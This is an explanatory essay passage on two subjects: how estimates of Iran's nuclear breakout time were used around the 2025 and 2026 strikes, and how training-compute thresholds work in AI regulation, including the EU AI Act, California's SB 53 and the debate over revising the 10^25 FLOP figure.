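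FPRI's main technical objection was that Iran could put its stored centrifuges back into use, a point Kuperman also made a few months later. North Korea, the only precedent for disabling such equipment, had reversed many of the steps faster than expected. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies Iran's programme, could not think of any way to disable the machines that would take Iran more than six months to undo. Outsiders also did not know how many machines Iran had. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA official, had said that Iran might be storing thousands more of a better model, or parts for them, outside its declared plants.

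FPRI also believed that the estimate described an unlikely event, because it was based on Iran making its material at Natanz, the main enrichment plant, which other countries could bomb. A government that expected an attack would prefer Fordow, a smaller plant deep underground, where enrichment would take longer but bombs might not reach.

The article's last argument was that Iran might be less likely to attempt a breakout if it expected a prompt military response than if it expected months of discussion. Taken literally, this implies that a breakout time of two months was safer than one of twelve, which few of the deal's opponents would have accepted. The point about stored centrifuges has held up better, since the final deal let Iran keep them.

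A one-year breakout time became a benchmark again after the United States left the deal in 2018. When President Biden's negotiators tried to restore the deal in Vienna, opponents objected that it might now give a breakout time of only six months because of what Iran's engineers had learned. Responsible Statecraft's *Don't listen to Iran deal opponents' phony complaints about 'breakout'* answered that they were comparing the restored deal with the original instead of with having no deal. It estimated that without a deal, breakout time was already about a month and falling. It also noted that many of these opponents had cheered the American withdrawal, which had led to the shorter breakout time they were complaining about.

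This reply is right that a six-month breakout time was better than a one-month one, whatever anyone thought of the twelve-month figure. But comparing breakout times can't show whether six months was worth what Iran would get in return.

### Iran's use of the number

Iran could change its breakout time, though it could not control what American politicians said about it. Its reversible breaches of the nuclear deal, starting in 2019, look like bargaining, since Iran could later undo each one in exchange for sanctions relief. In 2015, FPRI had warned of a similar tactic, saying that Iran might try to extract concessions by no longer giving up enriched uranium, on the assumption that nobody would start a war over inaction.

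Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) describes the result as a long hedge, in which Iran signalled that it could build a bomb without building one.

At talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, Iran offered steps that would partly reverse the fall in its breakout time. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, reconstructs the offer from officials' descriptions and recordings of American press briefings. Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it at up to 20 percent to fuel research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, and it would dilute its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

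The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, judged the offer partly by its effect on breakout time. He told reporters that Iran had chosen 20 percent to "peel off two months from the enrichment cycle". Davenport could not tell how Witkoff arrived at two months. Witkoff also seemed to have ignored Iran's offer to keep no stock of enriched gas.

Davenport works for the Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, but she thinks the offer fell short of what was needed to prevent a bomb and regards it as an opening bid. Two days after the meeting, the United States and Israel attacked. Iran had shortened its breakout time to gain leverage, but this also gave its enemies a reason to strike, as Brewer's study of the previous two years would suggest.

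### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), both governments justified the attack by saying that Iran was dangerously close to being able to make a bomb. In his speech announcing the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu made the stronger claim that Iran had recently taken unprecedented "steps to weaponize this enriched uranium" (All Israel News).

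Several estimates of Iran's progress were circulating. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* compares American and Israeli intelligence estimates, drawn mostly from leaks and public statements. Sherman (2026), in the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites one by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, and Michigan Public (2025) reports one by David Albright, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme.

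| Source of the estimate | Time | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025, in Sherman | About 1 week | Material for one bomb |
| US intelligence, in CSIS | 1–2 weeks | Material for one bomb |
| Mossad, in CSIS | 15 days | Crude nuclear device |
| US intelligence, in CSIS | At least 3 months | Deliverable weapon |
| Albright, in Michigan Public | About 6 months | Rudimentary bomb |
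| Netanyahu, in All Israel News | A few months to a year | Nuclear weapon |

American estimates of how long Iran would need to produce the material agree closely, and CSIS found that Israel also expected a rapid breakout. Estimates of the time needed to build a weapon range from 15 days to a year, partly because they refer to different kinds of weapon. A headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/17/25* (2025) gave a longer time than any of these, reporting that American intelligence put Iran "years away".

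Netanyahu's estimate was not extreme, since it was longer than the one CSIS attributes to his own intelligence service and overlapped with Albright's. The dispute was over his statement that Iran had begun to weaponise. In March, American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but President Trump said in June that he believed Iran was "very close" to having one.

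CSIS reports that American and Israeli analysts worked from shared intelligence about Iranian computer modelling and experiments that might shorten the path to a crude bomb. The Americans wanted more conclusive signs before calling this weaponisation. The Israelis, who had failed to foresee Hamas's attack in October 2023, preferred to act on early warnings.

Both sides could quote the IAEA's findings. *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (FactCheck.org, 2026) cites the agency's report of 31 May, which found "no credible indications" of a continuing, undeclared and structured weapons programme but expressed serious concern that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons to be producing 60 percent enriched uranium. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles found at three undeclared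 sites (UN News, 2025). The agency had concluded that these sites were part of a structured programme that ended in the early 2000s. Grossi said he could not assure anyone that Iran's present programme was wholly peaceful until Iran resolved such questions.

### The war of 2026

After the June strikes, Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. By November the White House had softened this to "significantly degraded". On 21 February 2026, a week before the next attack, Witkoff told Fox News that Iran was "probably a week away from having industrial-grade bomb-making material". A few days later Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told Sherman that Iran would most likely need months to enrich even a small amount of uranium to that level and turn it into enough metal for one weapon. Rebuilding the bombed plants would take years.

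The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February. That day Trump said Iran had "attempted to rebuild" its nuclear programme since the June strikes. Two experts told FactCheck.org they knew of no evidence for this, although satellite images from January showed repairs at two of the sites.

On 2 March, Grossi said that his inspectors did not have the access they should have, but that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" (UN, *IAEA / GROSSI BOARD OF GOVERNORS*, 2026). *IAEA says no evidence Iran is building a nuclear bomb* (Vakulyuk, 2026) reports that he also warned on social media about Iran's large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium and its refusal to grant full access.

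Witkoff's claim was about material, but on 4 March Trump made a much stronger one about a finished weapon. "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says Iran was two weeks away from nuclear weapon* (2026). The closest published estimate seems to be the Mossad's 15 days to a crude device, which was made before the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants.

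Two weeks later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate two versions of her agencies' assessment. In her written statement, quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), she said that the June strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability". She did not read that passage aloud. According to the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said instead that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure".

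Both versions can be true, since a country can clear rubble and repair roofs without rebuilding its centrifuge halls. But people would take the spoken version as supporting Trump's claim of 28 February and the written one as denying it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked her why she had departed from her text. When a congressman asked her the next day whether Iran had been weeks or months away, she stood by her earlier answer that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat, according to ABC News.

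### A week, on two conditions

Witkoff's figure had a basis. American officials had been giving a breakout time of about a week since 2022, and Sherman found experts who could explain where it came from. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute said that the centrifuges Iran formerly operated could have enriched one bomb's worth of its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade in a few days. Brendan Green, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Cincinnati, called one week "reasonable IF the preconditions of having the uranium and the centrifuges are met", but he did not know whether they were.

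Until June 2025 inspectors could confirm that Iran had both the uranium and the working plants, so officials lost little by leaving these conditions out when they quoted breakout times. After the strikes neither condition was safe to assume, because most of the uranium was probably under rubble and Singh knew of no centrifuges in operation. Soon after the strikes, CSIS worked out two scenarios that show how much the breakout time depends on these conditions. Both assume that Iran had thousands of centrifuges stored away from the bombed plants.

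| Uranium stock | Enrichment plants | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Working as before June 2025 | A few days to 2 weeks |
| Accessible | Rebuilt with stored centrifuges | About 1–3 months |
| 20 and 60 percent stocks destroyed or buried | Rebuilt with stored centrifuges | At least 6–12 months |

All three rows are estimates of breakout time, and each may be sound under its own assumptions. Witkoff quoted the first when the known facts were closer to the second or third, so his figure was misleading even if it was sound under its assumptions.

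The experts who answered "months" also made assumptions. Kimball supposed that Iran might have a very small number of working centrifuges at an undisclosed site. Singh was fairly sure that some had escaped the strikes. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS thought satellite images suggested that two of the three bombed sites had resumed operations, whereas Albright saw no sign of an effort to revive a weapons programme and called it "essentially on hold". Witkoff could have been right if Iran had secretly set up a large plant and recovered its uranium, but unlike Kimball, Singh and Green, he did not tell his audience what his answer depended on.

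A claim is also hard to check when a senior official leaves out its conditions. Reporters asked the White House how Iran could be a week from bomb material if the United States had obliterated its programme. In Sherman's account, the press secretary answered that the strikes had destroyed the facilities but that Iran might try again one day, an answer consistent with a breakout time of years.

### The case for acting early

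The governments that attacked Iran had a better argument than the one based on a breakout time of weeks. On 2 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or a year and a half Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about it. According to Davenport, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said Iran would use these forces as a "conventional shield" behind which it could engage in nuclear blackmail.

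This argument holds that the chance to prevent a bomb was running out, even if a bomb was not close, and that attacking early would take a smaller toll than attacking late. Netanyahu made a similar case about the 2025 strikes. i24NEWS's *With or without an agreement, Iran will not have a nuclear weapon* reports his argument that Iran had been speeding up its programme while moving important nuclear and missile facilities underground. If air strikes would soon be unable to reach the programme, waiting for proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon could leave it too late to stop the programme by force.

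Supporters of early action could also point out that a lack of evidence meant less once inspectors had lost access. Iran had refused to let them see the bombed sites, held uranium with no convincing civil use, and had hidden nuclear work before. Israel had recently suffered an attack that its intelligence services had failed to predict.

Davenport identifies a weakness in the argument that missiles were about to make Iran immune. If they were, it is hard to see why American negotiators did not raise them. Witkoff told reporters that the administration had deliberately left missiles out of its talks with Iran so that governments in the region could deal with them.

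Attacks may also increase the danger they are meant to remove. Chatham House warned in June 2025 that Israel's strikes would strengthen those in Tehran who wanted a bomb as a deterrent. That October, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defence minister, said on Iranian television that if he could return to the 1990s he would support developing a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. His remark does not show that the government had decided to build one, and Davenport notes that the American threat assessment of March 2026 did not indicate such a decision.

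Netanyahu has since said that without the 2025 strikes Iran would already have atomic bombs. If Albright's estimate of six months to a rudimentary bomb is right, Iran would have had time to build one. But Netanyahu's claim is true only if Iran's leaders would also have decided to build one, and nobody can test that now. The case for acting early therefore depends on what Iran's leaders would have done and how long an attack would have remained possible, and breakout estimates help very little in judging either.

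### Estimates without inspectors

Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. It could state that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent, and about six tonnes enriched up to 5 percent. It knew less about the centrifuges, because Iran had not let it monitor their production since early 2021.

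The IAEA has not been able to verify the stock since. Grossi has said that the 60 percent material would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In early 2026 the agency reported that it was buried near Isfahan, but inspectors could not go there to check.

Iran has another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material.

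Any breakout estimate now starts from a stockpile figure about a year and a half old and an unknown number of centrifuges. Emma Sandifer of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told FactCheck.org that the damage to the plants has probably made the true breakout time longer. The damage has also made the estimates much less reliable. Her colleague Shawn Rostker told Sherman that any precise figure was "murky and highly assumption-based". Officials can cite the shortest estimate to alarm the public or the longest to claim success, and inspectors have no recent measurements to correct them.

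The IAEA's loss of access also makes a long breakout time less useful, because governments have only the time left after someone detects the attempt. If breakout takes six months and nobody detects it for five months, they have one month to respond. American and Israeli intelligence might detect it sooner, but governments can no longer count on the IAEA to do so.

Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence, as of November 2026, that Iran had used the gap to move closer to a bomb. The agency could not rule out that Iran had moved the uranium or enriched it further. On 15 November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent to fuel nuclear propulsion, though this was not an official decision. The next day a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged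 sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

The IAEA's board met that week. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Iran blamed the attacks for the standoff and said it had no guarantee that its enemies would not use the inspectors' findings to choose new targets.

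At the start of December 2026, the war was in its tenth month, talks were deadlocked and speculation about fresh strikes was growing. Vice President JD Vance had said in October that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war, but Murphy noted that it was unclear what Vance meant. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials expect verifying Iran's uranium to be a "heavy slog" even if Iran lets the inspectors back in.

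## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement treats an AI model, or its developer, differently. Training a model past the threshold may require the developer to report to a government, or create a legal presumption that the model is risky. Some proposed treaties would ban training above a set amount, but no measure in the table does.

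| Measure | Threshold | What passing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video | An indication that the model is "general-purpose", with duties on documentation and copyright | Non-binding, issued July 2025 |
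| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Signed in December 2025, effective from January 2027 |

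EU law calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The American measures count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but this currently makes little difference because AI training mostly uses floating-point arithmetic.

The EU's threshold is now backed by penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

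Both state laws use compute to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model, but their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a very large model would therefore have fewer duties than an established company that trained the same one.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the executive order cannot repeal any of them by itself.

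### How officials chose the figures

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before a model exists, so the Act presumes them for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only a handful of models had reached that level. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 5 × 10^25.

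The American executive order, signed two months earlier, set a threshold ten times higher, which no publicly known model had reached. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass that threshold. President Trump had revoked the order in January, which ended the reporting duty. Some companies may have had to report before then, because the order also covered training that was planned or under way.

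The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission set the lower European threshold. A recital to the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, or weights, should usually count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with about a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose 10^23 as the threshold.

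The Commission first proposed 10^22, as Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them only for research.

The 10^23 figure is only an indication. In the Commission's view, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

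### What counts as training compute

A provider can estimate training compute from the design of the model, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

One of the Commission's eight models was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed that the chips achieved half their peak speed and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 percent, the estimate would have been about 4.6 × 10^23. The developer knows what share of peak speed its chips achieved, but outsiders usually have to guess.

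Providers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, and they must document their assumptions. An operation counts the same whether the chip performs it at high or low numerical precision.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. A recital to the AI Act covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and the Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

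| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests that do not improve the model |
| Making training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Making training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one (distillation) |
| | Training separate models that score answers during training |
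| | Research whose only product is knowledge for the staff |

So if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The exclusions are partly practical, because a developer could hardly work out how much of its past research contributed to a particular model, or how much compute other people used to generate text it found on the internet.

Specialists have disagreed about whether to count fine-tuning toward compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the main training run. They said that the known relationships between compute and performance applied only to pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute, and that repeated fine-tuning by many companies would be impractical to track.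 Erben and colleagues, in their 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended including by default all computation that directly changes the weights of the deployed model.

Lennart Heim is an author of both works. Between the two, developers released models trained to reason at length before answering, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

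Even when fine-tuning is counted, training compute can be a poor measure of a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. If an improvement adds 1 percent to the compute count but has the effect of a five-fold increase, even an accurate count will not reflect most of that effect.

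Developers also update their models often, and Erben and colleagues note that it has become hard to tell a new model from a revised one. The European Commission deals with this by treating everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. The compute total keeps growing with each update, so a model could pass the threshold after its release. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

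### Notice before training

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips months ahead, the date on which a provider "learns" this is open to argument. Erben and colleagues proposed using the date when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and asked for a clearer rule on how certain the developer has to be that the model will meet the threshold.

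Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should similarly estimate their total training compute before the main run starts, and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they should keep monitoring their use of compute. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists, when all it has is the developer's estimate and plans.

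To check the estimate, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the hardware and design methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. As with nuclear declarations, it is easier to confirm the runs a developer has declared than to establish that it has declared them all.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text from July 2026, allows this only "exceptionally" and based on the model's specific characteristics.

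The provider bears the burden of proof. The guidelines advise it to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

A provider can't successfully contest the classification by promising good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe because of its safeguards still poses a systemic risk that must be managed, so the provider still has its duties, though it may use the safeguards to meet them. Those duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments, even while the provider is contesting the classification. If the facts later change substantially, the provider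 must notify the Commission again.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to "the most advanced models", and the Commission accepts that this standard changes over time. A model of a given ability should therefore become easier to exempt as others overtake it, but each provider has to argue for its own model's exemption.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It must conclude, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and numbers of business and individual users.

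The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can designate the model, treat the duties as having applied since the model met the threshold, and impose a fine.

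### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way for governments to find models that deserve a closer look. They want governments to use that closer look to decide what safeguards those models need.

Heim and Koessler begin with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. Better prediction tends to go with greater capability, which tends to bring more risk because more people can misuse the model and more rely on it. Each of these links is weaker than the one before, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge when they call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm".

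They prefer training compute to the alternatives because a first filter has to work early and cheaply. Capability tests give better information about risk, but they are expensive and can't be run until there is a model to test. The number of users gives some indication of a model's reach, but nobody knows it before release. "Effective compute", which adjusts the count for better training methods, is a closer proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold spares small developers without having to define them.

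Any fixed threshold gives some developers a reason to stay under it, but Heim and Koessler think compute is fairly hard to game because using less of it generally produces a less capable model.

In their view, a company above the threshold should have to study its model's risks and report what it finds to the government. Governments could also require precautions, as long as they later lift any that prove unnecessary. The EU mostly follows this pattern. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it and reduce the risks it finds, but the law doesn't prescribe the same safeguards for every provider.

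### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Newer, smaller models often outperform older ones many times their size. To fix a threshold, a government has to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and Hooker thought nobody could do that reliably. She expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly, and recommended that governments that wanted to keep thresholds adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

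Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misdescribes both the existing rules and the purpose of a threshold. A threshold used as a filter only has to select a group of models that includes most of the worrying ones, so it doesn't need to predict particular abilities.

This is a reasonable defence of the EU's system, because officials can correct the filter in both directions. It is a weaker defence of California's. Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, whatever it can do, and no official can designate it as one. From 2027 a state department will recommend changes to the definition each year, but legislators would have to adopt them.

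Erben and colleagues still defend compute as a measure, but they concede more to Hooker, agreeing that the threshold has to change. They advise against using a threshold to track a fixed level of capability over time, since better training methods keep lowering the compute that level requires. They would instead use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and raise it as the largest training runs grow.

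A relative threshold would do this automatically. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, close to what Erben and colleagues want. But a developer could not be sure in advance where the threshold would be, because a rival's training run might move it. A model could also escape regulation without becoming any safer, simply because someone else had trained a bigger one.

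Heim and Koessler are less sure that the threshold should always go up. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. But better methods also bring small companies above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models near the threshold pose little risk would be another reason to raise it. The direction depends on whether the government wants to monitor the most advanced models or every model above a certain level of danger.

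### Small models and specialised ones

Some models are dangerous without being large. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order evidently treated a given amount of compute as a sign of greater risk in these models than in others.

The AI Act has no such provision. The power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model that only simulates weather or physical systems from these rules, even at 10^24 FLOP, and a narrow biological model would presumably be excluded too. Epoch searched for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so the main threshold would not have caught one even if it covered them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained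 with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other kinds of regulation to deal with part of the problem.

Distillation produces a different kind of small model, a versatile one trained on a larger model's answers. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it can greatly understate the compute needed to produce the smaller one. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, had a separate rule for models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That rule addresses distillation more directly, but someone still has to find out which models were distilled from which.

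### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The EU's count of training compute excludes this compute, except what a developer uses to generate private training data. Two models with the same count can therefore perform very differently, depending on how long each runs.

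Erben and colleagues treat this as one of the main challenges to compute thresholds, along with training in which a model learns by practising against itself.

The practical effect on the EU's threshold was limited at first. Epoch lists o1 and its successor o3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But Epoch thinks the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the threshold. If developers can get frontier performance from small models by running them for longer, the threshold will miss more of the models it is meant to cover.

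Adding inference compute to the total would be a poor remedy, because most inference happens after release and depends on how popular the model is. A modest chatbot with 100 million users could have a higher total than a far more capable model that few people used. Popularity also matters to risk, but the number of users measures it more directly than compute does. It would be better to keep training compute as the early filter and test what the finished model can do when given plenty of time to work, since a short test may underestimate its abilities.

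### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch has published a list of 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list runs to about the middle of 2025, so the current total must be higher. Epoch found another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

Most of these estimates are rough, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 as high-precision and 10 as speculative. When it lacks details of the training, it often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of the test models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, although the model had used only 7.9 × 10^24.

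A developer can estimate its model's training compute much more accurately than outsiders can, and the EU expects that estimate to be within 30 percent. Outsiders checking whether a company should have filed a notification will often be unable to tell whether its model is near the threshold.

Forecasts agree that the number of models will grow quickly:

| Threshold | Date | Forecast number of models | Source |
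|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45–148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80) | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | More than 200 (61–528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch's figures in brackets come from a scenario in which investment stalls and one in which it booms. Epoch also counts only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a performance record, and excludes later versions built on the same training run.

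Growth in the largest training runs drives these numbers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so it increases tenfold in roughly 20 months. A threshold set at the frontier when legislators agree on it can be well behind the frontier by the time anyone enforces it. Epoch concludes that regulators will need to either handle many models or raise their thresholds.

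### The dispute over the EU's figure

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. In its FAQ, the Commission says it must do this when technological developments make it necessary, but the Commission itself judges when that is.

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, before the duties began, the French government called for an urgent review of the threshold and a new one by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, proposed 10^26 FLOP on the grounds that the existing figure was too blunt and caught models less capable than those the law was meant to cover.

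By July 2025 the French and German governments were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France had an interest in the change because its leading AI developer, Mistral, has two models on Epoch's list, with estimated training compute of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would release both from the presumption.

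Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has often warned of its dangers, also supported changing the threshold, so the case for revision didn't depend on national interest. The Act's definition supports their position, because a figure meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as those models grow.

The size of the increase matters more than either side's general argument. Epoch gives a training-compute figure for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold in mid-2025 would have removed the presumption from the other 23, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. That would have covered fewer than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend, unless all eight models without a figure were also above 10^26. An intermediate threshold would have fitted their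 aim better in 2025, but it would probably be too low now.

The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider, politically contentious effort to simplify EU digital law. In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

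The Commission can review the threshold without changing it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. When the Commission's power to impose fines began in August, the threshold was still the one negotiators had agreed on in 2023.

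Delay in updating a threshold has some advantages. A provider planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when the model is ready, which would be difficult if the threshold changed every few months. Setting the threshold too low is also safer than setting it too high if the main burden is paperwork, because a provider can contest the presumption, while a risky model below a high threshold is not covered unless somebody notices it.

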